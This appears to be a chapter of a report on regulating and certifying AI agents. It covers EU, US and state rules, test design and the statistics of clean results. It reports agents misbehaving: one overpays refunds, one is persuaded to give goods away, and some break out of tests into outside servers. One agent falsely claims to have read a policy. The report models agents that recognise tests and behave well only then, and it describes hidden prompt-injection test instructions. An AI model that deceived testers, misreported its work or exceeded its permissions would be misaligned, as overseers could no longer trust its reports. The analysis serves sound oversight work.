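Companies choose whether to buy AIUC-1 certification and which agent to submit. A law can remove both choices. Legislators can decide which systems need an outside assessor, what the assessor may demand to see, and whether a product can be sold without approval. The European Union has gone further than most governments, but its AI Act lets many companies assess their own systems, and it doesn't require any assessment of the refund agent.

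### Two routes to the EU market

Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already cover. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and complete a conformity assessment before selling the system.

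Under internal control, set out in Annex VI of the Act, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation and decides whether to issue a certificate.

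| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Seven of the eight listed areas, including hiring, education and credit | The provider, by internal control |
| Biometrics, the eighth area: identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits or recognizing their emotions | The provider may choose internal control if it has fully applied the official European standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, a notified body |
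| Products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under those laws, normally a notified body |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore approve its own product. A new version of RIOT, the art installation that read emotions from faces, would fall under biometrics and might need assessment by a notified body.

The notified body starts with the technical documentation, which describes the system's purpose and design, the other software it interacts with, its data and the arrangements for human oversight. The documentation also describes the provider's tests and includes dated and signed reports of them. Where relevant, the notified body also gets access to the data sets the provider used for training and testing.

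The notified body relies on the provider's tests unless they fall short. It may first ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, but if it still isn't satisfied, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model, including its internal parameters, only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

This is stronger than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which doesn't require the auditor to run the system. But the duty to test depends on the assessor's opinion of the provider's tests, and a test report can look excellent because of what it leaves out. An assessor who read the August report, in which the refund agent refused every late claim, would have had little reason to be dissatisfied, and the agent would still have started to overpay in September.

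### Later dates and unfinished standards

The EU decided in June 2026 to delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the eight listed areas and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products under EU safety laws. Until then, any assessment under the Act that a provider advertises is voluntary.

The delay also gives the European standards bodies time to finish the harmonised standards the Commission requested, which turn the Act's general requirements into more specific ones. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of these standards, so a certificate under it creates no such presumption.

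*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft standard on quality management completed public consultation in January 2026. The main drafts on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias had not yet reached that stage. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts as soon as they passed a vote, skipping a later step.

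While the standards are delayed and the Commission has issued no substitute, the biometrics rule requires every high-risk biometric system to go to a notified body. As the standards arrive, more providers will be able to assess their own systems. Outside assessments could then become less common, although the self-assessments would have clearer criteria.

### How agents fit into the Act

The Act has no legal category for agents. Nannini and colleagues say legislators left it out deliberately, because they wanted a definition of AI that they wouldn't have to revise for each new design. Most agents clearly count as AI systems, but whether one counts as high-risk depends on its use and hardly at all on how independently it acts. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that answers customers and processes refunds normally has to meet only lighter duties, such as telling people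 they are dealing with an AI, and comply with data protection law.

The retailer can therefore let its agent pay out money without any conformity assessment under the Act. If the agent also decided which customers were creditworthy enough for installment payments, it would probably become high-risk, but its provider would still assess it internally. A notified body might have to take part in the assessment if the retailer added a feature that detects anger in callers' voices, because emotion recognition counts as biometrics. The payment tool can cost the retailer more than the anger detector, but the Act mainly protects people's safety and rights, not a retailer's finances.

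Even for a high-risk agent, an assessment before sale may be a poor guide to later behavior. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies on an unstated assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable. Their example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. In the first trial, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did substantially better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then ran at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

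The users and the setting had changed, and the new users were good at persuading the agent. An assessor with only the results from Anthropic's offices could reasonably have concluded that the problems were mostly solved. The Act requires a provider of a high-risk agent to consider foreseeable misuse, so a careful provider would have tested it on people trying to get free goods. But Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's main performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) a poor fit for agents. For example, a vending agent can state each item's price accurately and still agree to give the item away.

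Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. They want providers to begin with a complete inventory of what the agent can do, which systems and data it touches, and whom it affects. For the refund agent, that inventory would have included the case log from which it learned to pay late claims. Listing the log might have prompted someone to ask what happens when it contains a mistake, though nobody could have predicted the overpayments from the list alone.

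They also list agents' permissions among the unsolved problems and favor limits in the software outside the model. The retailer's check on purchase dates is one such limit. But as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically about agents, so a provider assessing its own agent had to decide for itself which limits and tests were adequate.

### What the Code of Practice adds

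The law treats an agent and the model it is built on separately. If the retailer's vendor builds on a model from OpenAI, for example, OpenAI has duties for the model and the vendor has duties for the finished system. The strictest duties on models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, more than two years before those for high-risk systems.

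The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign. The Code's safety and security chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

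For each of these, the developer has to evaluate the model before release, and its tests have to match the model's expected use, including the software around it and its access to tools. The developer must consider the products it plans to build on the model and how companies use similar ones. The tests also have to match what a capable misuser could get out of the model. For the agents that broke into Hugging Face, this should have led OpenAI to test both with and without ChatGPT's usual instructions, since the two setups produced very different behavior.

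The Code sets no minimum length for a test task, but a developer that intends a model to work alone for a day would struggle to argue that half-hour tests match the model's expected use. The Code also requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. It requires methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose, but doesn't specify which methods to use.

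Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or a reasonable search finds nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable while such evaluators are scarce, but it could cover many models.

These are the most demanding rules for agent-like tests in EU law, and they come much closer to the conditions in which agents fail than the documents a notified body reads. But they don't help the retailer much, because wrongful refunds are not a systemic risk. A developer can comply fully with the Code without ever testing whether its model follows a returns policy.

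It is also unclear how far the Act covers testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents that escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic were in tests that the companies had meant to keep closed. The exemption might not cover those tests if a closed test becomes a real-world test when the agent breaks into a real server, or if the model was already on the market. If the exemption does apply, some of the most serious agent behavior on record happened at a stage that the Act doesn't regulate.

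### The White House accord

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The two-page accord calls for four layers of checks at companies that train and deploy the most capable models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company's controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks or enters systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks those controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board receives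 everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The outsider's job is therefore to examine the company's safeguards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the job more broadly, as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The two descriptions could lead to quite different audits. Suppose a developer has an alarm that should go off when an agent contacts an outside network. An auditor could test the alarm by simulating such a contact, but to assess the agent, the auditor would have to give it a frustrating task and see whether it tries to reach an outside network.

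Mascellino's more detailed account makes the narrower reading more likely. An audit that narrow would still be useful, because an auditor could follow a few alarms from the first alert to the board committee and find out whether warnings get lost, as one did at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. But an alarm that passes every test can still miss behavior that nobody designed it to detect.

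The September text gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed that by December 31, 2026, they will form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

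In this sequence, the auditors can start a month before the standards they will need are in place. They can then point out weak standards before the company adopts them, but an auditor who helps write a control will later be judging partly their own advice. The auditors also have no deadline to finish, so a company could hire one in December, meet every required date and still have no audit result a year later.

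The accord creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, though, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

A separate set of agreements deals more directly with model behavior. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the center, part of the US government's standards agency, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. These let the government evaluate models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. Testing those versions is a sensible way to learn what a hostile state could do with a model, but it provides much less information about how the model behaves with its safeguards on, in a product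 connected to a customer's payments system.

### Three state laws

Three American states passed laws on outside audits in 2026, but only one of the laws requires any company to be audited. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws. The group campaigned for such audits and advised legislators on some of the bills, so it is not a neutral source.

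Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to have an independent audit every year. They must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it and update it annually. They must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. The law includes rules on the auditor's access, record retention and the publication of results.

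California passed two laws that set up a supervised market for AI audits. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards and procedures for the organizations that conduct the audits. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state should license auditors. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

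| Arrangement | What an outsider examines | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's safeguards | An auditor or evaluator hired by the company | Hiring by December 31, 2026, with no date for results |
| Federal testing agreements | The model's capabilities and security | Government evaluators | Before and after release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly whether the company follows the law and its own safety plan | An independent auditor | Every year |
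| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | To be settled partly by the new standards | Auditors on the state register | No audit required by these two laws |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet | A commission studies licensing | Possible bill in early 2027 |

A developer audited against its own plan can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. If the plan calls for short tests before each release, an auditor can confirm that the developer ran them and still miss misbehavior that appears only on longer tasks. Publishing the plans reduces this problem somewhat, because rivals, journalists and customers can compare them, and a developer may not want to publish the weakest one.

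The approach is better at catching broken promises. If a developer says it will investigate every case of an agent leaving its sandbox, the auditor can ask for the list of cases and check what happened in each. But the Illinois plans cover catastrophic risks, and most failures in ordinary products, such as wrongful refunds, are far too small to be included.

### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

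Many other governments have begun to write rules for general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places that have no developer of the most advanced models, counting the EU as a single jurisdiction. Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of four areas: assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

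But many of the rules have little force. Only 22% of the mapped provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost every public body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on its findings. If such a body found that a model attacks real companies when it gets stuck, it would have to rely on the developer to act voluntarily.

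The survey counts provisions, which differ a lot in importance. One enforceable paragraph in the AI Act may change more behavior than a dozen lines in national strategies. A government also has less influence over a model that a foreign company trained abroad, so it may be reasonable for these countries to focus on the businesses that use AI within their borders. Schwab and colleagues find that binding duties mostly fall on those businesses and on platforms. That could in principle help address behavior that appears only in deployment, since those businesses control the tools and permissions. However, the responsible regulators usually got their mandates before general-purpose AI existed, and they may not think to ask, for example, what a retailer's agent reads.

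### Should the law prescribe the tests?

None of these laws and agreements gives assessors a fixed list of tests with pass marks, and there are good reasons not to. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings, and that experts don't agree on the main risks. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for high-risk systems will first apply in December 2027. A list of tests written in 2021 would have suited programs that classify images or score loan applications, but it is unlikely to have covered agents that copy one another's cheating.

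A published test also loses value as developers prepare for it. They can train a model on similar tasks, and the model may learn to recognize them, which worsens evaluation awareness. A general duty to test well avoids this problem and lets an assessor respond to an incident immediately, while a legislature might need years to add a new test.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that "test well" can mean almost anything under the White House accord. The accord doesn't define who may do the assessments or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap. One auditor might spend a week reading a developer's test reports, while another might run the model for a month with live tools, on tasks it can't finish within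 the rules. The accord gives the public no way to tell these audits apart, and a developer in a hurry has a strong incentive to hire the first auditor.

Leaving the details to standards bodies doesn't fully solve this. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that AI companies help write the standards and keep a lot of discretion in applying them, which could weaken the limits on agents. Companies know the most about how their systems fail, so excluding them would probably produce worse standards, but they also have to pay for any test a standard requires.

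A law could instead set the conditions for testing but leave the choice of tests open. The Code of Practice already does some of this by requiring tests to use tools and software that match the expected use. An American law could require auditors to test an agent with its actual permissions, on tasks as long as its real ones, and to publish how many runs they did and which risks they left out. Legislators could write such a rule without knowing how future agents will fail. Buyers could tell whether a certificate was based on a week of reading documents or a month of testing.

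The main drawback is that long tests with live tools are expensive. Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to take part if assurance costs too much. A law could limit the strictest conditions to companies that can easily afford them, such as the six that signed the accord, and to agents that can do serious damage. The retailer's agent would then probably go without strict assessment again, unless the retailer's bank or insurer asked for the same evidence.

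## How agents are tested, and how much a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer's insurer asks for evidence from tests of the refund agent with its real tools and permissions. The tester has to put the agent in situations where it could do the wrong thing, record what it does, and repeat this often enough to draw conclusions about the next million claims. Testers have recently learned a lot about setting up such situations. Drawing conclusions from the results takes only simple arithmetic, but those conclusions are less reassuring than most buyers of certificates probably assume.

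### Building the test

The tester first builds a test environment by copying the order database, the returns policy and the case log, and replacing the payment system with a stand-in that accepts the same requests but moves no money. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea built similar environments for agents doing several routine jobs, including handling refunds. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), they modeled the stand-in tools on real ones and replaced details that looked fake. In earlier tests, agents that came across phone numbers such as 123-45678-9 had tended to treat the whole scenario as artificial.

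A second language model can play a customer who argues or loses patience. This makes the test more realistic but adds a source of error. The institutes' simulated customers sometimes invented details or made extra demands, so the testers had to give them stricter instructions.

The tester then gives the agent its usual tools and its usual instruction to settle complaints quickly, and adds a temptation. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests run by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the request was ordinary, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. The remaining tasks had no attacker but contained a trap, such as a password in one of a batch of posts to be published.

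Traps without an attacker are especially relevant to deployment-only behavior, because the refund agent overpaid without anyone attacking it. The tester could give that agent a refund request for shoes two days past the returns window, a case log that marks a mistaken refund as resolved, and a payment tool that would accept the request. She should also include a complaint that the agent can't settle within the rules, because Anthropic's security exercises lacked a comparable case.

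Because an agent can act differently each time, the tester runs each scenario repeatedly. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, two models attempted each of 79 tasks ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 39 of the tasks, and the other did so in 45. On about half the tasks, then, a single attempt could have shown either success or failure.

Grading covers every step the agent took. The Singapore and Korea institutes wrote 5 to 15 factual yes-or-no conditions for each task. For example, they asked whether the agent had put any passwords for software services into an email, which leaves a grader less room for opinion than asking whether it had disclosed anything sensitive. For the refund agent, the conditions might be that it looked up the purchase date before paying, paid nothing on late claims and told the customer the truth about what it had done.

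If an agent never sent the email, the institutes marked the safety condition as not applicable, so the agent got no credit for leaking nothing. In Korea's runs, this happened with 82% of the weakest model's safety conditions. A tester who counted them as passes would have rated that model as very safe, when it had mostly failed to do the work.

One of the institutes' runs shows why checking an agent's final reply isn't enough. The agent tried to open a company's data-sharing policy and got an error. It then said it had read the policy, and it followed one it had invented.

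### What testers have found so far

In the joint exercise, the two models tested on tasks involving fraud and sensitive information passed an average of 46% and 23% of them across nine languages. Some failures were not dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused an ordinary task or couldn't carry it out. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the ordinary tasks. The exercise dates from 2025, and current models are much more capable.

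More capable agents won't necessarily score better on safety. Canada's testers found that agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The testers suspected that the agents were worse at following the instructions when working in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The tests by Singapore and Korea show more clearly how much a tester's choices affect the result. Each institute ran the same three models through 11 scenarios ten times, for 660 runs between them. They built their test environments independently to find out whether this would change the findings (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). The models ranked in the same order in both places, but their scores were far apart. The best model met every applicable safety condition in 57% of runs in Singapore and 35% in Korea. If a certifier had set a pass mark of 50%, that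 model would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea.

Mistakes in the environment can also distort a score. In one task from the joint exercise, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. That error made an agent look worse than it was, but other errors could make an agent look better. If the retailer's stand-in payment tool returned an error on every late claim, the agent would make no wrongful refunds in the test, even if it tried to.

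Outsiders can also test products already in use, not just documents about them. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by a Singapore government agency, paired 17 organizations with 16 testing firms. The rules required an outsider to run technical tests on the whole application, and excluded checks of process alone. AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that almost all of the applications were already live. But only three used a language model to direct an agent's work, and 12 still had a person in the loop.

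The pilot's most useful finding for certifiers is that nobody had suitable test data ready. Standard benchmarks were rarely relevant and most organizations had few historical records, so testers had to create realistic cases using both human and AI effort. The AI Verify Foundation also recommends checking an application's intermediate steps, which its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* says "becomes a necessity" with agents. The foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how testers work, not of how many applications were sound. The program has since covered 30 applications, including a hiring agent, and Singapore plans to accredit the testers, according to the foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

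### A certificate that rests on simulation

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose certifying agents directly from simulated tests. The company first writes a machine-readable description of the agent's operating envelope, including the applicable regulations and how independently the agent may act. Software then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry's rules. Where a rule has a threshold, the software adds cases on either side of it. For the retailer, these would be claims one day inside and one day outside the returns window.

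A language model grades the results. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and one that passes less than 80% stays blocked. A digital signature ties the certificate to one version of the agent's code, model and rules, so a change to any of them voids it.

The idea is attractive because it replaces an auditor's general impression with a stated envelope, a list of scenarios and a score. The pilot results are much weaker than the design. Tuan and Sanyal want the scenarios to cover 95% of the applicable legal requirements, but their method covered 48% of a list of 125. They also planted 25 faults in agents, and scenarios from the four methods they compared exposed between 40% and 57% of them. Their own method exposed the fewest, though the differences between methods weren't statistically significant. No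 agent reached the 95% pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal deserve credit for reporting all this, since Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates.

The pass mark would be a problem even with better scenarios. Each set in the pilot had 30 scenarios, so an agent could fail one and still score at least 95%. An agent that fails one task in ten would pass about 18% of the time. Even with a true pass rate of 95%, the refund agent could mishandle one claim in twenty, and the average counts a clumsy explanation the same as an unauthorized payment. Tuan and Sanyal call their thresholds illustrative and would require more of agents with more autonomy. A certifier still needs to count actions that must never happen separately, though, and the acceptable count is usually zero.

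### Right once and right every time

A model that usually succeeds may still be unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times, then calculated how often a model would answer every variant in a family correctly four times out of four, which takes 16 correct answers.

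The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but met the stricter standard for only 86% of families on average. The gap can be much larger for slightly weaker models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 91% on a single try and 63% on the stricter standard.

How errors cluster matters for test design. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If its answers had been independent, it would have got all 16 right in about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did so in 92%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries. But failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others.

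Repeating a question can reveal inconsistent answers, but finding a blind spot that the original question missed takes a new variant. A tester with a limited budget should probably spend more of it on variants than on repeats. This is consistent with the joint exercise, in which Seah and colleagues found that going from five to ten attempts per task did little to reduce the uncertainty in the results.

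The percentages themselves don't apply to the refund agent, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made some model fail, and the models answered them without tools.

### What 5,000 clean tests allow

Suppose the refund agent passes all *n* tests. If the tests are independent and the agent fails on a share *p* of tasks, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

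| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true failure rate could be zero, but 5,000 tests with no failures, roughly the number of adversarial scenarios that Mindgard attributes to AIUC, can't rule out 600 failures in a million tasks. If an agent's refunds are capped at $100 each, 600 failures would lose at most $60,000, which a large retailer might accept. The same number would be far too many for an agent that can publish malicious software.

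A test of this size will usually miss rare failures. If the agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, the chance of seeing a failure in 5,000 tests is 1 − 0.99999^5,000, or about 5%, yet the agent would fail about ten times in a million tasks. Bad runs were more frequent in Anthropic's security exercises, at about one in 23,500, but even at that rate, 5,000 tests would have only a 19% chance of catching one.

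### If the agent recognizes the tests

Earlier evidence showed that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share *p* of real tasks, but recognizes a share *a* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tester then observes a failure rate of *p*(1 − *a*). The table applies this formula to 5,000 tests of an agent that misbehaves in 1% of real tasks.

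| Share of tests the agent recognizes | Failure rate in tests | Expected failures in 5,000 tests | Chance of a completely clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.1% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.05 | 95% |

In the last row, the tester would almost certainly report that the agent fails in at most 0.06% of tasks. In use, it would fail in 1% of tasks, nearly 17 times the reported maximum. The tester would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

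The table shows that an agent that recognizes nine tests in ten would still almost certainly get caught. To hide a 1% failure rate, it has to recognize nearly all of them. This could happen because recognizing one test probably isn't independent of recognizing the others. If every test customer has the same kind of fake phone number, an agent that notices the pattern can recognize the entire set. Removing the pattern may therefore help a tester more than running ten times as many tests.

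Nobody can currently measure *a* well. In the English part of the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues saw signs that the agent recognized the test in at least two of 156 tasks for one model and five for the other. These counts include only cases in which the agent revealed that recognition. In some of them, the agent carried out the harmful task while warning against doing so in the real world, so recognition can make test results too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

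### Where the other assumptions fail

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the tests are independent, that the grader catches every failure, and that the tests resemble real use. None of these assumptions is quite true in practice.

Tests are most obviously not independent when a tester repeats scenarios. Suppose the 5,000 tests are 50 scenarios run 100 times each, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the scenario. The tester then has only 50 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.06% to about 6%. For real agents, the bound is somewhere in between, because some of their failures are random. A certificate that gives the number of runs but not the number of distinct scenarios therefore omits the more important figure.

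A test set also loses its independence when the developer uses it to repair the agent. Suppose the agent fails three of 5,000 tests, the developer fixes those three cases, and a second run is clean. The second run shows that the repairs worked, but it doesn't support the 0.06% bound on the failure rate, because the developer has fitted the agent to these tests. The tester needs new tests that the developer hasn't seen.

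Failures in use may not be independent either. An average of 600 in a million could mean one wrongful refund every few hours, or 600 in an afternoon because many agents read the same mistaken entry in the case log. The bound is the same in both cases, but the retailer can stop the wrongful refunds much more easily when they happen slowly.

Graders make mistakes too. In the joint exercise, two language models graded the agents' work, and people graded it separately. Depending on the language, one model's grades differed from the people's on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other's on 23% to 41%, and the models were usually more lenient. In one case, people correctly judged a request to move money out of stolen accounts to be malicious, but the models classified it as harmless. In the exercise by the institutes in Singapore and Korea, which used narrower yes-or-no conditions, grades on safety differed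 in 18% of the runs that people checked. The narrower conditions may not explain the whole difference, because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

If a grader misses half of all failures at random, the bound only doubles, from 0.06% to 0.12%. It is much worse if the grader misses the same kind of failure every time, as Mohammadi's did by reading only the agent's replies, because running more tests doesn't help.

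Checking a grader by hand takes a lot of work. If a person rereads 500 of the 5,000 transcripts that the grader passed and finds nothing wrong, the same arithmetic shows that the grader could still have missed failures in up to 0.6% of runs, ten times the bound the tester hoped to claim. It takes less work to plant known failures among the transcripts and count how many the grader catches, but this works only for kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

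The assumption that tests resemble real use is the hardest to meet. Suppose one real claim in a hundred involves an exchanged item, the agent always mishandles exchanges, and the tests contain none. The agent can pass all 5,000 tests and still make 10,000 mistakes per million claims. Tuan and Sanyal's scenarios had a similar gap, leaving more than half of the listed legal requirements untested.

A tester can also learn more from the same number of tests by deliberately departing from real use. If 2% of the retailer's claims are late, 5,000 claims chosen at random will include only about 100 late ones, and a clean result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% on those. If the tester instead runs 5,000 different late claims, a clean result lowers that bound to 0.06%. This is equivalent to at most 12 failures per million claims overall, if the agent fails only on late claims. Tests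 that concentrate on known dangers can therefore be far more informative than the basic formula suggests, but testers also need to include ordinary cases to catch unknown dangers.

### Using real work as the test

The best way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from records of real use. The retailer can take old claims, remove the customers' names, restore the order records and case log to how they were on the day of each claim, and let the agent handle the claims with a stand-in payment tool. These claims will have the odd prices, spelling mistakes and half-finished exchanges that a tester might not think to invent, and will give the agent fewer signs that it is in a test. The tester also has to set the system's clock back to the date of each claim, or every claim will look months late.

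Replaying logs also makes very large tests possible. If the retailer has 200,000 old claims, software can compare each refund with the purchase date, and a clean replay would lower the bound for that rule to 15 failures in a million. Replay works less well for conversations. If the agent asks a question that the clerk didn't ask, the log contains no answer, and the tester has to use a simulated customer. The old claims also come from people who were dealing with a clerk, and customers may try different arguments once they know that an agent can pay them.

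A company can avoid relying on old records by running the agent in shadow mode, where it processes current cases but its decisions don't take effect. Tuan and Sanyal did this with an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Using simulated tests, they then traced the problem to a rule that dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. Tests that used only names without accent marks would not have revealed this problem. But 27 correct cases are very few, and shadow mode can't show how customers would have responded to the agent's decisions.

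Staged release lets the agent do a small part of the real work. The retailer might begin with 1% of claims and have a clerk check every payment before it goes out. After 3,000 different claims with no mistakes, the bound is 0.1%, now based on real customers and the live case log. The retailer could then raise the share to 10% and check a random sample. The agent shouldn't be able to see which payments the clerk will check, or it could learn to behave well only for those.

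Staged release suits refunds, where a clerk can catch a mistake before it costs anything, but not an agent whose first serious error could do lasting damage before anyone reviews it. It also depends on checking the right thing, which OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update did not do. And the results of a small release may not show problems that arise only at full scale. While the agent handles 1% of claims, clerks write nearly all the entries in the case log. Once it handles most claims, it will be learning largely from its own decisions and those of other agents.

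## What keeps a certificate true after it is issued

The refund agent's prompts, tools and memory keep changing once it handles most of the retailer's claims, but its certificate describes the agent as it was on the day of the tests. Certification schemes deal with this mainly by repeating the examination at intervals. Some also require monitoring in use, reports of serious incidents, or a new review after a large change. If a company no longer meets the criteria, the certifier can suspend or withdraw its certificate.

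| Scheme | Scheduled checks by an outsider | After a change | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Every year, with a full re-examination before the three years are up | The company reassesses its risks if it considers the change significant | The company monitors its own AI |
| AIUC-1 | Tests every three months and a reassessment every year | The company approves and tests the kinds of change it has listed | Logs and alerts, with some further monitoring optional |
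| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Periodic audits if a notified body issued a certificate, otherwise none | A new conformity assessment if the change is a "substantial modification" | The provider monitors the system and reports serious incidents to the authorities |

### How long a fault can last between checks

According to *Maintaining Compliance*, a lesson in an online course on ISO/IEC 42001, the first yearly audit usually comes 9 to 12 months after certification and the second after 21 to 24 months. If the retailer updates its agent every week, it will release roughly 40 to 50 versions before an ISO auditor returns.

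AIUC-1 requires tests every quarter. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for systems in the high-risk areas it lists and up to five for products covered by EU safety laws. During that time, the notified body audits the provider's quality management and may test the AI system again. A provider that assessed its own system has no certificate to renew and no notified body auditing it.

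The interval matters because a fault usually starts between two checks. Suppose the agent pays 5,000 refunds a week, averaging $90, and begins to pay one in a hundred outside the returns window, so the retailer loses $4,500 a week. If a quarterly test is certain to find the fault, it will last six and a half weeks on average and cost about $29,000. With a yearly audit that is also certain to find it, the average is 26 weeks and $117,000. If the retailer itself compares refunds with purchase dates every week, it will lose about $2,250 on average. These figures understate the losses under the outside checks, since an auditor or tester can easily miss a fault of this kind.

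In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance proposed certifying agents continuously, but the scheme is still a draft and not in force. It relies on the alliance's AI Risk Observatory, which the alliance describes as continuous monitoring and threat intelligence for agentic AI. For the retailer, continuous certification could mean that a certifier receives the refund records every day and suspends the certificate when late refunds exceed a limit. The retailer would then have to keep sharing customer data with an outsider, and someone would have to set that limit.

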